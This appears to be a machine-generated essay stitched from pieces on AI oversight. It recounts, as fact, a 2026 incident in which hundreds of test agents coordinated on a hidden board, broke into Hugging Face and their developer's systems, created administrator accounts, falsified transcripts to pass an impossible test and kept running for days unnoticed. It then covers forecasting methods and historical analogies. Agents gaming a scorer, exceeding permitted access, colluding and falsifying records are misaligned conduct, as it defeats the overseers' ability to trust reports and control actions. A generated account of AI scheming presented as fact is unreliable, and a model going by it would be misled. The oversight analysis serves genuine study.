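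METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible by accident, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among them. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

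| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents, during training |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and an OpenAI team notices some of this activity at around the same time |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm, and the staff on call trace it to ExploitGym but advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity makes an internal service fail, and OpenAI finds that they had taken control of it |
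| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that somebody has broken in |
| 19 July | Another alarm goes off at OpenAI, about activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI informs the public |

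Agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face at 4:38 a.m. on 11 July. The alarm came 8 days and 7 hours later, on 19 July, and OpenAI made the connection on the ninth day, partly by chance. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

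By then the attack had been over for a week, though no overseer at OpenAI had stopped the agents. Many of their runs had ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and the message board went quiet towards the end of the next day.

The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in a little more than five days, an average of about nine a minute. If each took ten seconds to read, two people working around the clock could have kept up with the average rate, though not with the busiest times, and some messages were hard to understand. Volume was therefore not the main obstacle. The managers responsible for responding to incidents did not know how important the board was, and OpenAI was not routinely monitoring the reasoning of agents in tests like this one.

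Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the signals that the company missed or failed to act on. The clearest came on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, when staff had found the right test and could have stopped it. Criticising them is easier in hindsight because strange behaviour is common in tests of this kind, but stopping this one would have done little more than delay its result.

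Outsiders could check only part of this history. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the days around the attack, not how the company detected and handled it. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable.

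Overseers also need records they can trust. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, always on a small scale. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if OpenAI keeps a second record that agents cannot reach.

### Stopping the agents, and slower discoveries

On 19 July agents were still breaking further into OpenAI's own systems more than four hours after the alarm. In the first hours of 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and shut down the message board. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym entirely. By 23 July the company believed it had shut down all work with the research model and related models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version that was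 still running. It took OpenAI nine days to find every running copy of a model in its own data centres, with the whole company helping and no sign that the model was trying to hide.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light, and expects them to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, the work had continued while staff were unsure. An hour would be much shorter than eight days, but it would still not prevent everything, because agents shared Hugging Face's credentials with one another 26 minutes after they first got into its data. They did not start running commands on its servers until 11 hours later, so a one-hour response could have prevented most of what followed.

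OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In its tests after the incident, agents given the instructions it uses for released models were over 100 times less likely to break into systems during ExploitGym. These results are encouraging, but the company produced them itself, for an incident it already understood. Later agents may behave in ways that the monitor has not been tested on.

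Less dramatic incidents have taken longer to discover. OpenAI's agents also probed American government websites that summer, including a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme, on 18 June. OpenAI knew about this in August, 44 to 74 days later, and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the Medicare probe. At Anthropic, Claude's action on 18 July was discovered 72 days later, on 28 September.

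### When a human supervisor makes a difference

| Case | Time until overseers noticed | What stopped the machine | Could people undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | Minutes | An automatic five-second halt | Mostly, by cancelling the worst trades |
| Knight Capital | Very little after 9:30, following 89 minutes of unread warnings | Staff, after about 45 minutes | Hardly at all |
| Patriot and the Tornado | Until after the missile hit | Nothing | No |
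| Hugging Face | 8 days until OpenAI's alarm | The agents' runs ended | Partly, since the company could replace credentials but not recover copied code |

People noticed faults in the trading systems much sooner than in the AI agents, even though the trading systems were much faster. Prices are public, and a broker's losses show up in its accounts within seconds. The agents' message board harmed nobody at first and had no effect that anyone was measuring. OpenAI discovered how much control the agents had gained in early July only because the agents overloaded a service that other people needed. A slower or more careful agent might have gone unnoticed for longer, so speed alone is a poor guide to how hard an agent is to supervise.

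Requiring a person to approve each action is a common safeguard, but an opinion article in The Cipher Brief explains why it often disappoints. There is little point in using the machine if the reviewer redoes all its work, but the approval may mean very little otherwise. The article gives an example from outside AI, a Microsoft programme in which engineers in China maintained American government systems while "digital escorts" in the United States entered the changes for them. Reviewers like these escorts, who were less skilled than the engineers and often did not understand what they were entering, delay the work without making it much safer.

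The article argues that some decisions are now too urgent for such delays. It cites figures from an industry tracker showing that the average time between the announcement of a software flaw and the first attack on it fell below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. If these figures are roughly right, a company that waits two days for somebody to approve each repair will often be too late. Automatic repairs are easier to justify than automatic attacks, because a company can usually reverse a bad repair to an isolated system. The article therefore proposes separate rules for reversible and irreversible actions.

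Armies are buying AI agents for command posts on the promise that people will oversee them. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and warns that an operator's presence is not enough to count as oversight. Agents that delegate work to other agents give the operator more to follow and less time to intervene. The paper leaves open whether people can supervise such systems effectively, because finding out would require experiments with human operators as well as tests of the machines.

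Such experiments could start from the accidents, giving operators the Tornado crew's one minute, or five, and a second source of information that does not come from the machine. Researchers could also vary what happens when an operator is unsure. At OpenAI on 27 June, requiring the test to stop until somebody had explained the alarm would probably have mattered more than having a faster or cleverer reviewer.

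## How such transitions are forecast, and how good the forecasts have been

In July 2026 OpenAI needed nine days to find and stop every running copy of one model. Whether nine days would be fast enough in 2028 depends on how capable agents are by then and how much oversight has improved, so anyone planning oversight has to forecast both. Forecasters usually extend a trend, measure how quickly followers catch up with leaders, ask experts, or look up how long similar advantages lasted.

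### An 800-year trend in small arms

Extrapolating a trend requires a quantity that has changed regularly, and finding one can be difficult. No single property of infantry weapons improved steadily between the Middle Ages and today. Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019), in *Discovering a Regularity*, therefore combined four of them: projectile velocity V in metres per second, effective range D in metres, projectile mass M in kilograms and rate of fire R in rounds per minute. They used data on more than 120 weapons, mostly from western Europe and the United States, to find this index:

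index = 0.0000011 × V^2.0 × D^2.35 × M^0.61 × R^0.39

A Brown Bess musket of 1722 fired three 32-gram balls a minute at 457 metres per second and was effective to 75 metres. The M27 assault rifle of 2008 fires up to 700 four-gram bullets a minute at 900 metres per second and is effective to 550 metres. The rifle scores about 1,000 times as high as the musket, and its longer range alone accounts for a factor of 108.

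The researchers tried five growth curves. They rejected ordinary exponential growth, partly because it implied that rate of fire hardly mattered, and preferred a curve on which growth itself speeds up:

log₁₀(index) = 1 + 0.00000827 × (year − 1200)²

On this curve, the first tenfold improvement after 1200 took about 350 years, while one starting in 2000 would take about 70 years. The curve accounts for 95.5% of the variation in the data, but Kott and colleagues chose the exponents in the index to make it follow the curve, so the close fit is less impressive than it sounds.

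In a better test of the method, Kott and colleagues fitted the curve using only weapons known by 1800, or by 1900, and compared its forecasts with later weapons. The average error was 11%, apparently on the logarithmic scale, where an 11% error in a value of 5 means being wrong by a factor of 3.5. This is still good for forecasts up to two centuries ahead.

The trend implies that a weapon in 2050 will score about six times as high as the best one in the data. Kott and colleagues checked whether known research could produce such a weapon. Bullets that were 10% faster and 80% heavier, with computerised aiming that extended the range by 70%, would almost exactly reach that score. This is a good check, but they thought the gain in range could be anything from 50% to 100%, so they had some freedom to pick a figure that fit the trend.

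The trend also predicts individual weapons poorly. A handgun of 1350 scores only about a sixth as high on the formula as a longbow of 1180. The index also leaves out who owned the weapons, so its rise over eight centuries does not show how one army after another gained a lead and lost it.

### METR's time horizons

For AI agents, the best-known trend is in the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation measures it:

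1. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, of which there are over a hundred, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The geometric mean of their successful times is the length of the task.
2. An agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers check whether it cheated.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the length of the task, and reads off the length at which the rate is 50% or 80%.

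The curve has this form, where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of 4 hours.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long a task takes people, and agents usually finish several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being about even on each. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Knowing in advance which tasks fall into each group would be more useful to an overseer than knowing the horizon.

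METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026 it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024 (METR 2026). The newest figures, from November, come from a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months (cited in Faisal 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

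To see how much the choice matters, suppose the horizon was 40 hours in November 2026 and we want to forecast when it will reach 2,000 hours, or one working year. That is a 50-fold increase, or 5.6 doublings.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon reaches a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17-fold | Spring 2028 |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | Summer 2028 |
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | Early 2030 |

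The trend has a short record. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. By the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, doubling every seven months would have brought the best model to about 6 hours, and doubling every 89 days to about 76 hours. The reported figure is about 40 hours, six or seven times what the original seven-month trend predicted. This comparison is approximate because the tasks changed in between.

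A faster trend may not last either. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training models by rewarding successful attempts) took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. If the November figure is right, the pace had not yet slowed.

### Why long horizons are hard to measure

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used until this autumn. When an agent succeeds at nearly every task, there are too few failures to determine the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR staff called the measurement "extremely noisy". At 3.6 months per doubling,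 progress from the bottom of that range to the top would take more than a year.

Cheating also makes a model's time horizon harder to measure. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating attempts.

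METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would shift a forecast by about four months. The growth rate could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

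In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports new measurements on longer and more open-ended tasks. The agents did badly on some of these tasks. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

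Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the trend is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace large numbers of workers, because the tasks are unrealistic and the human sample is small and biased. METR's researchers had already listed several ways the tasks differ from real work: a computer can score every task, no other agents are involved, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures but pointed out that these mostly covered programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. I think most forecasters would say that Witkin goes too far. Still, a trend in checkable tasks is a weak basis for predicting when agents will have good judgement.

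### The same trend in real work

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the trend with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, he estimates a horizon for real research tasks of 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Extrapolations from benchmark scores gave horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Forecasters had expected a gap of up to tenfold, because people who know a project work much faster than the newcomers whose times METR measures.

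A gap of 33-fold is only five doublings, or about 20 months at four months each. Naam's more serious claim is that real work is also improving much more slowly than the benchmark. OpenAI reports that from March to October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight. Fitting METR's curve to these figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of each range, gives:

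| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much more slowly than METR's, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. Neither OpenAI nor Naam published this calculation, and two points are very few for fitting a curve, especially since the 80% horizons lie well outside the range of the data. But if it is right, the agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones, which would explain why people looking at the same agents disagree so much about their progress.

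The 50% horizon is closer to what agents might achieve when they can try repeatedly and need to succeed only once, as in an attack. The 80% horizon is more relevant to an overseer deciding what to delegate without checking, though an agent that fails one time in five still needs a lot of checking.

### How far behind the followers are

A second method measures how long followers take to match a leader. For each model that sets a record, a researcher finds the first follower to match its score and counts the months between them. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by about four months. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

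Combining a lag with a doubling time gives the size of the gap in ability:

gap = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

| Doubling time | Gap with a 4-month lag | Gap with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.5-fold | 2-fold |
| 4 months | 2-fold | 3.4-fold |
| 3.6 months | 2.2-fold | 3.8-fold |
| 89 days | 2.6-fold | 5.3-fold |

A given lag means a larger gap when progress is faster. Even if the lag and the doubling time stay constant, the gap in hours grows. If both are four months, followers are at 20 hours when the leader is at 40. A year later, the leader would be at 320 hours and the followers at 160.

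The way people calculate average lags can make them too short. Suppose followers matched four record-setting models after 3, 4, 4 and 5 months, and nobody has matched a fifth after 9 months. Averaging the completed cases gives 4 months and ignores the model with the longest lead. People also usually measure lags from public release dates. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes the analyst Peter Wildeford as saying that companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a lag of four months from public release is seven months from first internal use.

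These lags compare AI systems with each other. If a regulator or small company monitored agents with an open model, its monitor would be roughly four to seven months out of date. An AI company can monitor its agents with its latest model and have no lag. But a lag in months can't describe people reviewing without AI tools, because human reading speed does not double every four months. Even if every developer's models were equally capable and the lag fell to zero, unaided reviewers would be no closer to keeping up.

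### What experts got right

In the 1990s, several American authors predicted what military technology would exist in 2020. Kott and Perconti (2018) took 81 of these forecasts from five sources, one of them a novel, and had ten senior Army scientists grade them from 0 to 1 (*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*). A forecast counted as true if anyone in the world had tested a finished system, offered it for sale or put it to use, even experimentally. The average grade was 0.76.

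Forecasts about information technology did better than those about weapons, protection and vehicles, scoring 0.87 against 0.65. Forecasts about sensors scored 0.95, while those about weapons for direct fire at visible targets scored 0.50. An earlier study of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 found a similar difference, perhaps because computers were already improving steadily. These results are encouraging for forecasts about AI.

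Kott and Perconti graded the forecasts generously in some ways. They accepted any date up to 2020 for a predicted event, whereas another study they cite required the event to happen close to the predicted year, and found that only 14% of technology forecasts for more than ten years ahead were successful. They also acknowledge that they did not count technologies the forecasters had failed to predict, so a forecaster could score 100% and still miss a decisive invention.

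The defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon has graded his own forecasts. In 2000 he rated how far 29 technologies would advance by 2020, expecting revolutionary change in two (computer hardware and software), high change in eight and moderate change in the rest. In *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, he left 19 ratings unchanged. He revised all eight "high" ratings, lowering seven to moderate and raising robotics to revolutionary, and raised two others from moderate to high.

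Judged by his own revised ratings, O'Hanlon was right about 19 of 29 technologies. Someone who rated every technology "moderate" would have been right about 24, but wrong about computers, which mattered more than most of the other entries together. Counting correct forecasts is a poor way to judge a forecaster when a few technologies have most of the consequences.

O'Hanlon thinks he failed to foresee two things, the rise of robotics and the vulnerability of computerised armies to cyberattack. Both came from combinations of technologies that he had examined one by one. The second is especially relevant to how advantages end. He correctly predicted that computers would improve, but missed that armies buying better ones would also give their enemies something to attack.

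O'Hanlon (2022), in *Military Innovation and Technological Change*, expects faster change by 2040 than in the previous twenty years, driven by computers, robotics and AI. He recalls an American general saying about five years earlier that the United States might be a decade away from being able to build a robot that decided for itself whom to kill. O'Hanlon thought such a robot was still close to a decade away when he wrote.

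### The Soviet bomb and today's expert panels

Forecasts of when an advantage will end are rarer. One example is the American estimates of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, warned that another country with good scientists could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought it might take as long as twenty. In 1946 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953.

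Three weeks after the first Soviet atomic test on 29 August 1949, before everyone concerned had heard about it, a CIA memorandum still gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. The most probable date was nearly four years late, almost as long as the American nuclear monopoly had lasted.

Groves knew more about the bomb than almost anyone, but much less about the Soviet project. He also overestimated how well the United States and Britain had secured the world's uranium. The scientists made better forecasts by asking how hard it would be for any capable country to build a bomb. People inside an AI company could make Groves's mistake, since they know their own agents far better than they know what rivals or overseers are building.

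The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, about AI. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that such AI existed. Assuming this happens by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

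It is too early to check these dates, but the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress. People closer to the research have sometimes underestimated it too. thezvi reports that METR's staff did not expect substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR estimated a speed-up of about two times. Naam adds that economists attribute much of the acceleration to increased spending and other inputs, so it is less clear how much the forecasters misjudged AI's own contribution.

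Other forecasters have overestimated the speed of AI progress. According to Naam, AI would by now be completing tasks that take people months in the original AI 2027 scenario, a well-known 2025 forecast of a very rapid takeoff. Even on METR's tasks, which are favourable to AI, it has only reached tasks that take people a week.

### From past durations to a survival estimate

A base rate is how often something happened in comparable cases. The leads between rival powers examined earlier lasted roughly 0.5 years for British radar, 3 for HMS Dreadnought, 4 for German armour, 4 for the atomic monopoly and 15 for stealth. Three of the five lasted more than three and a half years. This base rate of 60% is a first estimate of the chance that a similar lead would last that long.

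Leads that are still going need different treatment. Leaving them out makes leads look too short if many of them are long, and so does pretending that they end today. Statisticians solve this by going through the endings in order and multiplying the chances of surviving each one:

chance of lasting beyond t = product of (1 − leads ending ÷ leads still under observation), for every ending up to t

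Suppose a sixth lead is two years old and has not ended. The radar lead ends first, while all six are under observation, so the chance of a lead lasting past that point is 5/6. By year 3, only four are still under observation, and one of them ends, which cuts the chance by a quarter. At year 4, two of the remaining three end. The chance of a lead lasting more than four years is therefore 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/3, or 21%.

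A lead that has already lasted two years is more likely to reach four years than a new one. A new lead has an 83% chance of lasting two years and a 21% chance of lasting four, so a lead that has reached two years has a 25% chance (21% divided by 83%) of lasting another two.

### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to make such estimates without any comparable cases. If someone observes a thing at a random moment in its existence, the fraction of its life that has passed, r, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The remaining life is (1 − r)/r times the present age. This exceeds k whenever r is below 1/(1 + k), so:

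chance that the remaining life exceeds k times the present age = 1 / (1 + k)

Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. His rule gave a 50% chance that it would stand for between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later. One success with a range that wide is weak evidence for the rule, and people are more likely to retell the cases in which it worked.

Suppose coding agents have had an advantage over human reviewers for two years. Gott's rule gives a 50% chance that it will last at least two more years and a 10% chance that it will last at least 18 more. The survival estimate gave a 25% chance of another two years, half the figure from Gott's rule. The two calculations are equally simple, and the results are not robust in either case.

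The survival estimate depends on which cases are included. American aircraft carriers provided an advantage for half a century, and mounted archers had one for two thousand years. Adding these two cases raises the estimated chance that the agents' advantage will last another two years from 25% to 50%. Adding leads that ended within weeks would not change this estimate, because the agents' advantage has already lasted longer than they did, but it would greatly lower the estimate for a new lead.

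Gott's rule needs no list of past cases, but it assumes that somebody asks the question at a random moment. A guest who applied it an hour after a wedding would give the marriage an even chance of ending within the next hour. If people always started to worry about an advantage during the first half of its life, the chance of it lasting at least as long again would be 100%, not the 50% that the rule gives. If they noticed it only when it was about to end, the chance would be close to zero. Many people began asking about AI agents after the attack on Hugging Face in 2026, so they did not ask at a random moment.

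A faster pace of change also affects the two methods differently. If rivals now respond four times as fast as they did in the twentieth century, an advantage that has lasted two years is equivalent to a historical one that had lasted eight. Two more years would make it equivalent to one of 16 years. Only the stealth lead lasted beyond eight years, and it ended at 15, so this single case lowers the survival estimate from 25% to zero.

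A constant fourfold speed-up would not change Gott's estimate, because it shortens the past and the future equally, but acceleration would. If the pace of events doubles every year, the next two years will contain four times as much change as the last two. An advantage that has lasted two years then has a 20% chance of lasting two more, instead of 50%, and its median remaining life falls from two years to about ten months.

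This correction may not be right for oversight. Software monitors may improve as quickly as agents do, but companies still take months to hire and train reviewers, and legislatures can take years to pass a law. An advantage that ends only when people change an institution may last as long as it would have in 1950.

### Arrival dates and end dates

| Method | Arrival of a capability | End of an advantage |
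|---|---|---|
| Trend extrapolation | Yes, while the trend continues | Only with a second trend for the other side |
| Catch-up lags | Yes, for followers | Only for a lead over other AI developers |
| Expert judgement | Yes, and better for information technology than for weapons | Possible, but experts must also understand the other side |
| Past durations | No | Yes, if the cases are comparable |
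| Gott's rule | No | Yes, with a very wide range |

Better data on AI agents would improve forecasts of when agents will gain an advantage over their overseers. It would do little to improve forecasts of when that advantage will end, because that happens when overseers catch up or find a countermeasure. METR measures agents on a common scale every few months, but nobody publishes a comparable series for how well people and their tools detect what agents do.

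Even with such a series, the end would be hard to date. Suppose that agents can carry out tasks four times as long as those their monitors can reliably check, and that the length agents can handle doubles every four months. If the length monitors can check doubles every three months, they catch up in two years. If it doubles every 3.6 months, they need six years, and if it doubles every 4.2 months, they never catch up. ErnestScribbler's variations changed METR's doubling time by up to 10%, and errors of that size in both trends would be enough for monitors forecast to catch up in six years never to do so.

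## Where the comparison between past advantages and AI holds and where it fails

Base rates from past advantages are useful only if the past cases resemble the present one. In some ways they do: AI agents and steppe riders both exploit the slowness of the people who have to respond, and overseers, like Yan You in AD 11, can understand a problem long before they can solve it. But there are also important differences, some of which could make AI agents' advantages last longer than past ones, and others of which could make them end sooner.

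| Difference | Effect on the agents' advantage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers build, house and power the agents | Shorter | Strong for now |
| Overseers can use comparable AI | Shorter | Good for AI developers, weaker for everyone else |
| Software spreads faster than ships or aircraft | Shorter, mainly for leads between developers | Strong |
| People cannot become as fast as agents | Longer | Strong |
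| Agents multiply and improve while overseers prepare an answer | Longer | Strong for numbers, fair for ability |
| Overseers may lose their independent judgement | Longer | Thin |
| Dependence makes switching off expensive | Longer | Plausible, but with few measurements |
| Agents may not act as one side | Unclear | One well-documented incident |
| Physical processes limit what speed is worth | Unclear, because it depends on the task | Good for physical work |

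### Owning the machines and using them

The Aztecs had no way to stop more Spanish ships from arriving, but an AI agent's overseers could end its advantage by cutting the power, because it runs on hardware that other people supply and maintain. Control over supplies has not always protected rulers, and some who hired steppe horsemen were later overthrown by them despite having fed and paid them. But the mamluks who seized Egypt could live off its harvests, whereas an agent that broke away today would still need people to make chips and run power stations.

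Cutting the power is crude, however. Switching off OpenAI's data centres in July 2026 would have been quicker than the nine-day search for copies of one model, but it would also have stopped everything else running there.

Overseers can also use the agents' own technology from the start. Menelik spent years buying rifles before he could face an Italian army, while a company that trains a new model can use a second copy as a monitor the same day. A school or small firm has to rely on whatever monitors it can buy or download. Even a capable monitor can be unreliable, as KataGo's defeats by a much weaker player showed.

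A finished AI model is a file, and anyone with access can copy it far faster than a navy can build a ship. This shortens one developer's lead over another but helps overseers less, because they have to install countermeasures on one system after another. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out in *Superintelligence Strategy* that software in critical infrastructure can go unrepaired for years or even decades, because some systems cannot stop for an update and the developers of others have gone out of business. A new kind of agent could therefore be available everywhere while power grids and waterworks still lack defences against it.

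### People who cannot speed up

After the Spaniards brought horses to Chile, the Mapuche learned to ride and could then move as fast as the Spaniards. Human reviewers can't catch up with AI agents this way, because an AI tool doesn't make them read faster. A tool can summarize a thousand actions, but a reviewer still has to read the summary and decide whether to trust it.

Hendrycks wrote in 2023 that computer chips operate at least a million times as fast as neurons. At that ratio, an AI system would have the equivalent of 11 days to think for every second a person has. But the ratio only compares chips with neurons, and a language model needs billions of calculations to produce a single word, so today's agents are far slower than that. In August 2026, Anthropic's agents each made about one decision every 80 seconds. Unlike people, though, agents can still become much faster.

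Agents also change while overseers develop countermeasures. The mounted archers of AD 1200 fought much as those of 200 BC had, so a countermeasure that took many centuries to develop still worked against them. If a company needs six months to design, test and install a monitor, and the length of task that agents can complete doubles every four months, then by the time the monitor is in use, agents can complete tasks 2.8 times as long as they could when design began.

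Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider a much faster case, in which a company runs 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works at 100 times the human pace. Even if the overall speed-up were only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year. During six months spent working on a monitor, AI would then advance as much as it would have in five years at the old pace. METR's estimate for Anthropic in 2026 was about twofold, so the tenfold figure is still hypothetical.

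People currently decide when to train, test and release each new model, so they can hold one back until its monitor is ready. A Han general could not delay the Xiongnu until his army was ready. This difference will matter less if companies let agents do more of the development, or if competition pressures them not to wait.

### Losing judgement and becoming dependent

An overseer who relies on one AI to monitor another may gradually lose the ability to notice when both are wrong. In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) uses "cognitive surrender" for people's tendency to hand exhausting, uncertain thinking to a model. He imagines governments whose AI systems compete with one another so quickly that leaders are afraid to take back control.

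Mazarr tested strategy scenarios on Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and had the models react to one another's moves. The results, which he describes as anecdotal, suggested that agents could trade dozens of moves a day. A government with enough staff could follow that pace, since 36 moves a day is one every 40 minutes. The danger is greater if the staff have stopped forming their own opinions. The colonoscopy study offers some evidence of lost skill, but not enough to say how quickly overseers would lose theirs.

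Competition can also stop overseers from using judgement they still have, as in Hendrycks's scenario, where companies drop their checks to keep up with rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues add that people would meanwhile lose the skills needed to take over again, and that turning the systems off would become as impractical as turning off the power grid.

A hypothetical hospital group shows how this could protect a faulty agent. The group's managers suspect that the agent ordering their drugs is making mistakes that could cost $10 million. On average, they gain by switching it off if

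chance that the suspicion is right > cost of switching off ÷ harm prevented

In the first year, the people who used to order the drugs still work there, and switching the agent off costs $50,000 in overtime. The managers should switch it off if there is more than a 0.5% chance that they are right. Five years later those people have left, and switching the agent off would force the group to close wards and cost $5 million. The managers should then switch it off only if the chance is above 50%, even if the agent has become no more capable.

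In a 2025 paper, Jan Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of process gradual disempowerment. They argue that governments and companies have served human interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of this work, institutions could function while paying less attention to what people wanted. The process would then be harder to reverse, because voters and employees would have lost much of their power to demand change.

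This argument is plausible, but the evidence for its later stages is mostly analogy. Overseers can still switch off important systems, as OpenAI did with its research model after the attack on Hugging Face. But that model was unreleased, which made it easier to switch off than a system that hospitals depend on.

### One side or many

Comparing AI agents with the Mongols or the Spaniards assumes that the agents are all on the same side. Hendrycks expects many different agents, because armies, companies and individuals want them for different purposes. Agents working for rival companies would often have reasons to obstruct one another. But he also thinks agents could cooperate on a scale that people cannot, since a person can maintain only 100 to 200 meaningful relationships and an AI system might maintain millions.

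In the Hugging Face attack, about 700 agents worked together without anyone telling them to, which shows that agents will not always act separately. But they ran on only two models and were taking the same test, so their goals were much the same. It is still unknown whether agents with different developers and different employers would join forces.

Agents would keep part of their advantage even without cooperating or sharing a plan. Steppe tribes had to unite to conquer an empire, but a single tribe could escape from an army. Likewise, separate agents might still act faster than anyone can review their actions, and companies could still become dependent on them.

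### Work that has to wait

Speed is worth less when a task includes waiting. If a share w of the work cannot go any faster, and an agent does the rest s times as fast as a person, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

Suppose a drug project takes four months of thinking and six months of laboratory tests. An agent that thinks 100 times as fast as a person would cut the total from ten months to just over six, finishing about 1.7 times as fast. If only 1% of a task is waiting, as might be true of breaking into a computer, the same agent would finish about 50 times as fast. Waiting therefore limits an agent's speed advantage much more in laboratories and factories than on computer networks.

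In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare the game program AlphaZero with self-driving cars. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but this took more than two decades because companies couldn't let unsafe cars practise freely on public roads.

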